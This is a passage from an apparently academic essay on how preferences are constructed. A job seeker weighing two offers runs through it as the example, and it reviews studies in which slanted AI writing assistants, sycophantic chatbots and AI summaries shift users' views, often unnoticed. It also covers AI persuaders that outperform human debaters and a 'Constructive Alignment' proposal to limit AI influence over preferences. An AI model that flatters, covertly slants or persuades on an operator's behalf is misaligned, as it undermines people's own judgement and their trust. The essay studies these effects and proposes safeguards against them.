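The audit matters even when the person takes part throughout the interview, because a model may still turn her words into numbers. If she says she hates commuting, the model might convert this into €500 a minute under one prompt and €200 under another. The two jobs tie at €437.50, so the wording of the prompt would decide which job the system recommends. It is safer for the woman to supply the figures, an ordinary program to do the arithmetic, and the language model to word the questions and point out conflicts. The model could suggest, for example, that her two prices disagreed because a slightly shorter commute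 would still make her miss dinner with her children, but only she could say whether that was true.

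## Limiting the AI system's influence on the answers

A printed questionnaire influences the people who answer it, but everyone sees the same page. A researcher who suspects that the wording affects the answers can print a second version, give each version to half the sample and compare the results. A language model bases its next question on what the person has just said, so two job seekers may have quite different interviews. It also offers phrases that a person may adopt, such as "so time with your children comes first". Whoever runs the system may also have an interest in the answer. Suppose a recruitment agency earns a fee if the woman takes Job A. She would find the two jobs equally attractive if she valued a minute of commuting at €437.50, so the agency gains from any conversation that leaves her valuation even slightly below that figure.

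It isn't clear how much tailoring adds to a message's persuasiveness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, while a larger 2025 project found only small effects. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) lists model biases and interviewer effects among the open questions for AI-led interviews.

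A system can influence a person's answer through the considerations it raises, how it words them, its agreement with her, and its summary of what she said. Most of the experiments concern opinions or advice rather than preference interviews, so they are better evidence that this influence can happen than of how often it happens in those interviews.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

An early experiment used GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, with hidden instructions to argue either for social media or against it.

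People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. People who wrote quickly were more affected, but the effect was still clear in the posts of those who took four to six minutes.

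Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. The researchers had chosen a strong slant to find out what such an assistant could do.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. It appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and covered topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports. The assistant also had more influence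 than a static list, which suggests that a printed survey with the same content would have had less influence. The team warned people before and after the task, but "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American.

### Considerations and wording

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how careful people can be influenced. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. Still, if a system mentions Job A's pension, training and colleagues but only Job B's commute, the job seeker could sincerely approve every consideration and end up with a lopsided list.

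People may miss a chatbot's slant because they expect it to be helpful. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants discussed defence spending with a chatbot that linked the issue to particular values. Support for spending rose when the chatbot argued for more of it in terms of economic stability and national strength. Participants often treated the chatbot as a neutral aide, but conservatives whose chatbot argued for lower spending were more likely to change the subject or reject its framing.

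Wording can change an opinion's strength as well as its direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had none. By contrast, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that readers thought the writers of political paragraphs were more opinionated when AI had helped them. The tasks differed, so both results may be right, but an interviewer can't correct for a model's wording by assuming that it always softens people's views.

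### Questions that make answers fit a formula

A designer can also word questions so that the answers fit the formula that will process them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then saw pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

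Training an algorithm on such answers requires an assumption about what people compare. One common assumption is that they compare partial return, the points collected along each path. Another is that they compare regret, the points a path gives up relative to the best possible play.

Suppose a vehicle is six moves from the goal. A three-move detour collects two coins but leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal, while three moves along the direct path collect no coins and leave it three moves away. The detour has a higher partial return (−1 against −3). But the final score is at most 40 after the detour (−1 − 9 + 50) and 44 after the direct moves (−3 − 3 + 50), so the direct path has lower regret.

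When the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret, people's answers moved towards the displayed quantity, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the quantities also moved their answers towards it, with ten people in each group. In a new game, people who had learned partial return still followed it more than an untrained group did, but training in regret made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that calculating regret, which was harder, had tired people out.

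Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a game with chance events, a question designed to favour a third formula moved answers significantly towards regret instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the details are uncertain, but the last result suggests that designers can't always predict the effect of their wording.

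Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express preferences, not what they want. This distinction works in the game because participants had learned what every outcome was worth. The job seeker has no table of points. If a system's questions train her to think in weighted sums, her answers will fit a weighted sum better, but that fit will be poor evidence that the formula describes what she wants. Swing weighting also trains people to think this way, but the interviewer does it openly and asks whether the attributes can be added.

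### Agreement and summaries

A model that agrees with everything can make a half-formed preference feel settled. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The 105 people who worked with a GPT model in its default form became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third. The paper shows mathematically how this can happen even to a rational person. If the model picks examples that fit her guess and she takes them for a fair sample, each one raises her confidence without testing the guess. People who received random examples saw some that contradicted their expectations.

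If the job seeker says that family time comes first and the system replies with three reasons why family time matters, she will probably feel more certain without having learned anything about whether a minute is worth €500.

She may also rate that interview highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. The flattery also made people less willing to repair conflicts with others, according to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. An operator who uses satisfaction scores to tune an AI interviewer may therefore be training it to agree with the people it interviews.

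Summaries influence people partly because they seem to add nothing of their own. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested AI summaries of Amazon reviews on 278 people. The summaries changed opinions of the products, negative ones more than positive ones, and people often underestimated this effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), a summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but its position did not affect what people intended to do. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, also found that news summaries from 27 models often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, than summaries written by people.

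These summaries covered products and public issues. The job seeker has an advantage when the summary is of her own words, because she knows what she said. But suppose she says she would hate two hours a day on a train, though she could read there, and the summary leaves out the reading. If she doesn't correct it, later questions will be based on a stronger dislike than she expressed.

### What people check after clarifying questions

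A system can record a person's preferences correctly and still make her less careful with the advice that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. Half the participants received the advice immediately. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, with a benefit and a downside listed for each option.

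The advice always followed the preferences people had just given, but in two of every three decisions it broke a requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock herself might get a plan that let her do so but delivered the lock in two weeks, when the instructions required it to be installed within one week.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
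| Accepted correct advice unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty advice unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |
| Said at the end that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% (difference not significant) |

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty advice. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without the questions and 24 with them, so there is little sign that people became worse at telling correct advice from faulty advice. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the advice fitted their preferences better.

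More worryingly, people who had answered questions were more likely to miss a fault in a part the questions had covered. Of these people, 60% accepted advice with a fault there, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Across both groups, people left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem.

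The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of reading advice that matches one's answer, and the choices about the flat and the lock were hypothetical. The pattern still matters for the woman whose nursery closes at six. A system that has just discussed her commute could recommend a job 50 minutes away, and she might miss the conflict with her 45-minute limit because they had already discussed it. An ordinary program should check her firm limits before she sees any advice. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding automatic checks of this kind and asking the user afterwards to compare the advice with her requirements, but they have not yet tested either.

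### Persuasion on request

An operator with an interest in the answer could influence it much more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a UK policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. AI systems moved people's agreement by about 13 points relative to a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn prizes of up to £1,000, moved it by 8.3 points. In a later experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

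These figures come from systems that were instructed to defend a position and persuade people of it. The researchers did not test the same models with instructions to help people make up their own minds, so the figures don't estimate the influence of a neutral interview. They do show how much influence the recruitment agency could buy while changing very little.

The systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they deliver. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An honest interviewer that explains one job at length and the other briefly could have a similar effect by accident. Short messages would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the coached debaters still moved people by almost 10 points. An operator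 also can't rely on people to reject false claims, because the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

Telling people about an interest may help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a card that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive purpose and practices reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with an otherwise identical card. People who saw the disclosure argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. The card worked better than Naaman's warnings, perhaps because it explained the chatbot's purpose, though the tasks also differed. The agency should therefore tell the woman that it earns a fee if she takes Job A. Disclosure is less useful against a bias the operator doesn't know about.

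### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The model comments on the woman's price for a minute only after the interviewer has recorded it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased system's answer. They changed their own answer in 33% of the trials where the system disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Recording the person's answer first therefore makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them. These were judgements of perception, and preferences may be easier to change. Asking first can also commit people to a hasty view, which is why Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task.

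*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) notes that AI interviewers can shuffle both questions and answer options, but this shows only that randomising the order is practical as a safeguard. Each person still hears only one order, so shuffling is mainly useful for detecting influence across many users. If people value a minute at €300 on average when they discuss pay first, and at €450 when they discuss the commute first, the operator knows that the order matters and by how much.

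**Balanced considerations.** The evidence that balance helps is indirect. Random examples exposed people to cases that a flattering model would have left out, but Zheng and colleagues gave balanced options to everyone who answered questions, with no one-sided group for comparison, so their study can't show whether balance helped. It does show that balanced questions can still leave people less watchful afterwards. In Jakesch's study, more than half of the people whose views the assistant opposed still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, so someone other than the user should check the balance. The check should cover the number and length of the points on each side, because the volume of claims seems to matter a lot.

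After one model interviews the woman, a second model with different instructions could argue against her provisional choice or repeat the interview from the other job's side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) built flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an AI system and confirmed that participants perceived them as intended, so different instructions can produce recognisably different partners. None of these experiments tested whether a second partner reduces the influence of the first, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls the effect of varying chatbot personas understudied. Two models may also share a bias, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that different models changed people's texts in similar ways. Their agreement would then prove little, but it would still be worth showing the woman where they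 disagree.

**Correction of the summary.** People can correct a model's statements about them, as Wojtowicz and colleagues showed, but they may not want to. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues objected to many of the ways AI had distorted their opinions, yet preferred the AI version even when they knew about the distortions. Experts may be no more critical. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites work in which experts accepted a model's suggestions with little revision. An untested improvement is to ask the woman to write two sentences of her own before she sees the summary, and then explain any difference between her sentences and the summary.

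**A retest without the system.** A week later, the woman answers the main questions again on paper. Researchers have used delayed surveys to measure how long persuasion lasts. That doesn't test whether a retest works as a safeguard, but the results help interpret one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 points of an original 12.9-point effect remained after five to ten months. So an unchanged answer after a week doesn't show that the system had no influence. A changed answer is more informative, but the woman may have forgotten a good reason, so she should see her earlier reasons before deciding which answer to keep.

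The log should be open to inspection and contain everything the woman saw, in order, including each version of the summary and her corrections, along with the model's version and its full instructions. In the 2023 experiment, the sentences that slanted the assistant never appeared on the participants' screens, so a transcript of the visible text would have contained the biased suggestions but not their cause. None of the experiments here tested whether open logs make operators more careful. The logs are useful only if someone reads them, and the woman should decide who may read hers, since it also records what she said about her children and her debts.

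## What could make a constructed preference defensible

If the woman with two job offers had no price for a minute of commuting before anyone asked, her interviewer has no earlier price to check her answer against. She may still have to defend the answer to herself when she signs a contract, and to her family when she misses dinner or brings home less money. Her preference is defensible if she can justify it to herself and to the others it affects, by how she formed it or by the tests it passes.

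Psychologists normally validate a new measure by comparing it with something they already trust. Gregory and colleagues considered this for contingent valuation. Economic theory offers the equilibrium market price as a criterion, but the goods in these surveys have no market price. Researchers can still check whether the results fit the theory, and some do. Survey values have come within about 50% of those from indirect methods, such as working out what a park is worth from what visitors spend on getting there. But the wide gap between buying and selling prices and preference reversals both contradict the theory.

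In 1978 the economist Herbert Simon distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns what a person decides given her goals and circumstances, from procedural rationality, which concerns how she decides. Gregory and colleagues drew on this distinction, and their five criteria for a valuation survey are procedural. Besides a sound process, other possible grounds for defending a preference are its coherence, its stability, the person's endorsement of it after reflection, and her satisfaction with how things turn out.

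### Two careful interviews

Suppose two interviewers who both follow the building code question the woman a month apart. One begins with travel and the evenings it takes up, and arrives at €480 a minute. The other begins with pay and what she would do with it, and arrives at €400. (Both figures are invented.) The jobs tie at €437.50, so Job B comes out ahead by €1,700 a year at €480, and Job A by €1,500 at €400.

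In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) argues that people often lack a complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this is rational. In the spirit of Simon, she proposes judging preferences by how people construct them. If someone gives different answers in two sound interviews, both answers are defensible by this standard. Similarly, the winner of a fair lottery has a good claim to the prize, even though she had none before the draw. But if the organisers draw twice and get different winners, they can't use the fairness of the draws to decide who should get the prize. Likewise, we can use a standard of process to reject a rushed or slanted interview, but not to choose between two sound ones.

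Coherence doesn't determine which figure to use either. The woman's answers were orderly within each interview, as were those of Ariely and colleagues' students after an arbitrary start. Her two sets of answers contradict each other, but she could remove the contradiction by giving up either figure, or by changing both to €440, a figure she never gave. The classic argument for coherence is that people whose choices between bets disagree with the prices they put on them can be led through a cycle of trades that loses them money. Hill considers this the best argument for treating the standard theory of rational choice as an ideal, but doesn't think it is enough. The argument has little force here, because an exploiter would have to keep interviewing the woman and persuade two employers to swap her back and forth.

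Each answer could also be stable. If the woman repeated both interviews after six months, she might say €480 and €400 again. *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) reviews many surveys that repeated the same valuation questions after weeks, months or years, and most of these surveys found similar answers. In Bangladesh, for example, 80% of people contacted six months after a survey on flood protection said they would answer in the same way. But the paper also reports experiments in which one night to think lowered people's answers by about 40%. The repeat surveys used the same procedure each time, so they couldn't show how much of the answer came from the procedure.

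Her endorsement can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose an interviewer shows her both figures and how she reached each. She might say that the travel-first interview reminded her of dinners she would really miss, while the pay-first interview made her think about a holiday she has no plans to take. She then has a reason for preferring €480. But this conversation is a third procedure, and a different conversation might have led her to endorse €400. Asking her to endorse that endorsement would only add a fourth procedure. It seems reasonable to stop once she has seen both answers and how she reached them, and another round no longer changes her mind. If she still stands by both, she can defend taking either job.

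Satisfaction with the outcome comes too late to guide the choice, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. A year into Job B, the woman may be happy, but she has no year in Job A to compare it with, and her happiness may depend on something nobody could have predicted, such as her manager. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it. In *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for governing how AI systems influence preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) note that this happens most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. She could therefore end up satisfied with either job. Outcomes are more informative across many people. If researchers randomly assigned hundreds of job seekers to one kind of interview or the other, they could see which group regretted its choices more.

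### What patient decision aids improve

Medical researchers have run trials of this kind on patient decision aids, which are pamphlets, videos or websites that set out a decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters most to them. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published its latest review of these aids as Stacey and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). The review combines 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covers 71 decisions, and includes evidence up to March 2022.

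| Outcome | Compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

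If 40 in 100 patients would make a matching choice with usual care, a ratio of 1.75 means that 70 in 100 would with an aid. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.44 to 2.13. The reviewers rate the certainty of this result as moderate because, according to Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, only a small share of the trials provided results on this outcome.

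It matters how researchers measure the match between a choice and a person's values, but *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 earlier reviews, found no consensus. One of those reviews covered 49 trials, of which 36 measured knowledge and only 12 measured whether the choice fitted the patient's values. In another, 44% of the studies used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice. Under this measure, a choice is informed if the person knows enough about the option and either likes it and takes it, or dislikes it and declines.

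*Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women, counted a woman as having good knowledge if she judged at least four of six statements about the scan correctly. Each woman also rated the scan on four five-point scales, such as frightening to not frightening, for a total between 4 and 20. The researchers counted a total above 14 as a positive attitude and one below 10 as a negative attitude.

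Because the measure requires knowledge, the score can rise without any change in how well choices fit attitudes. Suppose that 80 people in 100 act in line with their attitude, with or without a decision aid, and that 40 of those 80 know enough without the aid and 70 know enough with it. The number of informed choices then rises 1.75-fold, the same increase that Stacey and colleagues report, although nobody's choice fits her attitude any better. The actual trials may have improved the fit as well, but an increase in the combined score doesn't establish that they did.

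The choice of pass marks also affects the result. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, the plan for a trial with multiple sclerosis patients, set the mark for adequate knowledge at the score that the top 30% of patients reached at the start. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, criticise such thresholds and see problems in reducing informed choice to a yes or no. Two women with attitude scores of 14 and 15 may feel much the same about a scan, but only the one who scored 15 counts as having a positive attitude.

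The measure also gives no basis for choosing between the job seeker's two interviews. She would know the same facts after either one, but she would like and take Job B after the travel-first interview and Job A after the pay-first interview, and both would count as informed choices. A general attitude towards an option doesn't show what someone would give up for it, and it may have shifted towards the option they were about to choose, as the students' ratings of job features did.

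*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tests the fit between values and choices more clearly. In adaptive conjoint analysis, people compare options, and their answers are used to choose later comparisons and to estimate how much weight each attribute has. Adding it to a decision aid improved the match between patients' values and choices, but patients did not feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. Making people face trade-offs might well have this effect. An operator who judges interviews by how clear people feel afterwards could therefore drop the part that helps most.

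Decision aids certainly leave patients better informed. This makes their preferences better by the standard of process, since few people would call a choice sound if it rested on a wrong idea of the risks. Their preferences show no clear sign of being better by the standard of satisfaction. Average regret was 1.2 points lower with an aid, with an interval from 3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher. Perhaps the aids didn't lead to more satisfying choices, or patients in both groups came to like what they had chosen. Health outcomes linked to patients' preferences would be a better test, but Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* reports that no trial measured them and that evidence on whether patients stuck to their choices is inadequate.

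### A night to think

Decision aids add facts, but contingent valuation researchers have tested a simpler change. They describe a good one day and ask people the next day what they would pay for it. In a 1992 study in Nigeria, people who had a night to think said they would pay about 37% less for public water taps, and about 32% less for private connections, than people who answered at once.

Cook, Jeuland and colleagues combine four later studies, from India, Mozambique, Vietnam and Bangladesh, on what people would pay for improved cholera and typhoid vaccines. In each country, some respondents answered during the first interview and others had the night to think. Those given the night were less likely to say they would buy and more certain of their answers. Most of them said they had used it to consult their spouse or family. The effect remained when the researchers left out everyone who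 was unsure.

The extra time also made answers more coherent. *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines* (Cook, Whittington and colleagues, 2007) reports that people in the Vietnamese study who had a night to think made fewer choices that broke the rules of utility theory. In a study of sanitation in the Philippines, respondents offered more when the interviewer began with a higher price, much like the students who had considered their social security number, but this effect disappeared among those given time to think. If that result holds up elsewhere, a night's delay may be a better remedy for an arbitrary starting figure than a second figure, which didn't help Ariely's students.

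The results are mixed. In Ghana, time to think lowered offers for sewer connections only among households that already had piped water. In a related method, people discuss a proposal in a group, go home for a week, and come back to answer in private. These participants offered a quarter to half as much as people interviewed alone without time to think, but were less certain of their answers. When Cook and colleagues wrote, nobody had run a randomised comparison of this kind with the general public of an industrialised country. *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* has since tested time to think with 613 participants in a Swedish health study, who chose which findings from a genetic test they would want to receive. Those with extra time chose more consistently.

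Survey researchers often worry that people promise more than they would pay, and time to think may reduce that gap. The next day's lower answer may therefore be a better prediction of what people would pay, but whether it is also more defensible depends on why it changed. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues offer seven possible reasons. If people no longer felt pressure to please the interviewer, or remembered what else they needed the money for, the process improved. If they looked up information about the disease, they became better informed. They may also have worked out that a particular answer would serve their interests, in which case the later answer is tactical and reveals less about what they want.

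Consulting the family is harder to classify, because the answer may then be the household's preference rather than the respondent's own. That could be an improvement for a vaccine that a family would buy together. The job seeker's decision also affects other people, and she can defend it to them more easily if they had a say. But the interviewer should ask whom she consulted and whether she would have answered differently alone. A husband who wants the extra income may have overruled her, and the interviewer couldn't tell that from her answer the next morning.

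### Correcting preferences without a hidden self

Even if a guideline reliably changes answers, its defenders must explain why the changed answer has more authority. Robert Sugden, who doubted Kahneman's idea of a calm true self, made a broader objection in 2016 with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. They argued that economists who correct people's choices for bias assume that coherent preferences will remain once the errors are removed, as if each person had a rational agent inside a faulty psychology. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent. For example, an economist who says that putting the cake beside the till in the hospital canteen distorts what staff want would have to say what they want independently of where the cake is.

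The building code seems to escape this objection, because architects don't claim to discover the houses they design. But calling something a "fault" can bring back the assumption of an inner agent. Hill observes that many scholars accept that people construct preferences, yet call departures from a fixed ranking mistakes. These scholars still treat the ranking as an ideal, even though they no longer think it describes people's preferences.

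Hill would still call some answers irrational, such as preferring a treatment that cures 80% of patients to the same treatment described as failing 20%. We can see this mistake without assuming a hidden ranking, because the person has judged one treatment as if it were two. The woman who keeps her old weights after the pay range doubles makes a similar mistake, and she will probably withdraw them herself once she sees that she is valuing a minute at €1,000. Leaving out an objective, however, is a fault only if she wants it to count once reminded of it. An interviewer can therefore treat each fault as a suggestion that the woman may reject, without assuming that she has an inner agent.

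This reply doesn't fully answer Sugden. She accepts or rejects the suggestion in a quiet room, during an interview somebody else designed, and he could ask why her view there should outweigh her view on a crowded train. The best answer is probably that she asked for the interview because she wanted help with this decision, and she can ignore the result. A planner who moves the cake for the staff's own good has no such permission. Sugden's objection is therefore much stronger against correcting people's choices for them than against an interview they have sought, but it becomes strong again when an operator runs the interview without telling people what it is meant to correct.

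### Who decides what counts as a fault

A city council has the authority to adopt a building code for houses, and builders can appeal against it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade had no such authority, so a sceptic can say their code merely turns three researchers' ideas of good thinking into rules.

Agreement among professionals is one alternative. Johnston, Boyle and ten colleagues used the peer-reviewed literature to draw up best-practice recommendations for surveys that ask people to value public goods. Such a list depends less on any one person's taste, but it can still reflect the concerns of a profession. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues remark that researchers in this field tend to pick the design that gives the lowest values, to avoid accusations of inflating the results. When a survey determines the damages for an oil spill, low values favour the polluter. Cost also influences which guidelines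 survive. For example, surveys rarely give respondents time to think, partly because doing so requires a second interview.

Experts and the public may also disagree about what a well-informed person should know. Sprosen and colleagues describe a British study of breast-screening leaflets in which experts wanted scientific precision and detailed statistics, while participants preferred simple explanations. If experts set the knowledge test, some women will fail it because they don't know things they did not want to learn.

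Analysts can't avoid choosing, but they can find out how much each choice matters by calculating the result with and without a disputed guideline, as they would vary a disputed weight. Suppose a panel values the damage to a lake at $50 million when it excludes blame and $52 million when it includes it. The dispute about blame hardly matters. If the figures are $50 million and $90 million, the people who decided to exclude blame have largely determined the damages, and a court should know who they were and what reasons they gave.

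### A few careful people and the wider public

The woman can take a job without proving that other people would agree with her, but a government valuing a wetland has to answer to people who took no part in the valuation. Schwarz's 1999 commentary, *Defensible Preferences and the Public*, pairs the two subjects in its title. The building code makes them hard to connect, because fewer people can complete a more demanding interview, and their views may be less like everyone else's.

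Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had argued that a careful choice of small groups, as in the Lake Michigan procedure, would cover the range of opinion. An environmental organisation and a local chamber of commerce will list different attributes, and between them they may mention most of what other citizens care about. This is a good way to get a complete list, but it doesn't show how many citizens hold each view. If environmental groups value the loss at $90 million and business groups at $30 million, the average is $70 million with two environmental groups and one business group, but $50 million with one environmental group and two business groups.

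Besides asking the groups again about the judgements behind such differences, the analyst could ask a large sample of the public, as Gregory and colleagues also suggest. A sample seems safer, since groups may make concessions just to reach agreement. It would also supplement a panel's careful list with some evidence of how widely people share its weights.

That still leaves a gap between what the public thinks now and what it would think after a long interview. A government that adopts the panel's figure assumes that the rest of the public would have answered similarly after the same process. Researchers could test this by taking a random sample of citizens through the full procedure. If the sample arrived at about the panel's figure, the government could give everyone else that result as a reason for adopting it. If it didn't, the government should publish both figures and let an accountable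 body decide between them.

### Constructive Alignment

The same questions arise when an AI system talks to someone regularly over months. Researchers usually describe AI alignment as making a system act in accordance with people's preferences, values or intentions. Kanwal and Tran object that a system can meet this description by changing what people want. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to general values. These layers can conflict, they change over time, and people construct them partly through their dealings with technology. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five limits on how it may change that person.

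| Condition | Requirement | For the job seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit | The system doesn't deepen the clash between wanting more money and being home for dinner |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened | She still supports how she made the decision |
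| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone | Her price for a minute doesn't drift towards the one the agency prefers |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow, on average | She doesn't end up with a worse idea of train times |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | It helps her ask for more time before pressing her to accept |

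Kanwal and Tran express most of these as inequalities. For bounded influence, they compare a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline, and add up the differences:

Σ d(θₜ with the system, θₜ with the baseline) ≤ B.

Here θₜ stands for her preferences at time t, d measures the distance between two states of preference, and B is the total influence allowed. A separate limit applies to the difference at any one time.

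Suppose the woman has four sessions with an AI system and θ is her price for a minute. Her expected answers with the system are €420, €450, €480 and €480. With a printed questionnaire she would say €400 each time, so the differences are 20, 50, 80 and 80, which add up to 230. With a human career adviser she would say €410, €440, €470 and €470, so the four differences of 10 add up to 40. If the limit B is 100, the system exceeds it when compared with the questionnaire but stays within it when compared with the adviser. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while a human tutor may be the right comparison in education.

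The conditions can also conflict. If the woman learns that Job A's commute takes 80 minutes and not 60, her preferences may change sharply. This correction improves her beliefs but could exceed the limit on influence. Strictly, the system can satisfy both conditions by saying nothing, because epistemic integrity only forbids it from making errors worse. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may also help reduce errors where reliable evidence exists, but they don't require it to. That seems too weak for an interviewer, since few people would defend a job choice based on a mistake the interviewer had noticed but not mentioned.

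Keeping options open can conflict with inner coherence. While both offers stand, the woman is torn between money and evenings at home, and the measure adds that conflict to the total at every step. A system under pressure to keep the total low would do better by hurrying her into a decision. Kanwal and Tran give later conflict less weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Reflective endorsement has a different weakness. The person judges the whole period by the preferences she holds at the end of it, after the system has influenced them. If the system led her to value her evenings less, she would then approve of Job A. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this, but a strict limit would also rule out changes that people are glad of, such as giving up smoking. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a person with how she would have been without any intervention is inadequate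 when her existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

Kanwal and Tran also discuss an earlier, more cautious rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to hold. The job seeker's two interviews show how restrictive this is. Recommending Job B looks harmful at €400 a minute and recommending Job A looks harmful at €480, so the system could recommend neither. They reject the rule because it would often forbid any help, but without it someone has to decide which changes in preference count as improvements.

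They don't settle who should set the limits. They call their conditions "not uniquely correct" and leave the measures of conflict, the baseline and every limit for others to choose. In their model, designers and institutions determine how a system presents information and asks its questions. If the same people set the limits, the recruitment agency could choose a generous B and a pushy salesman as its baseline, then truthfully report that its system complied. The limits would have to come from someone with no stake in the woman's answer, such as a regulator or a professional body, and she should be able to see them.

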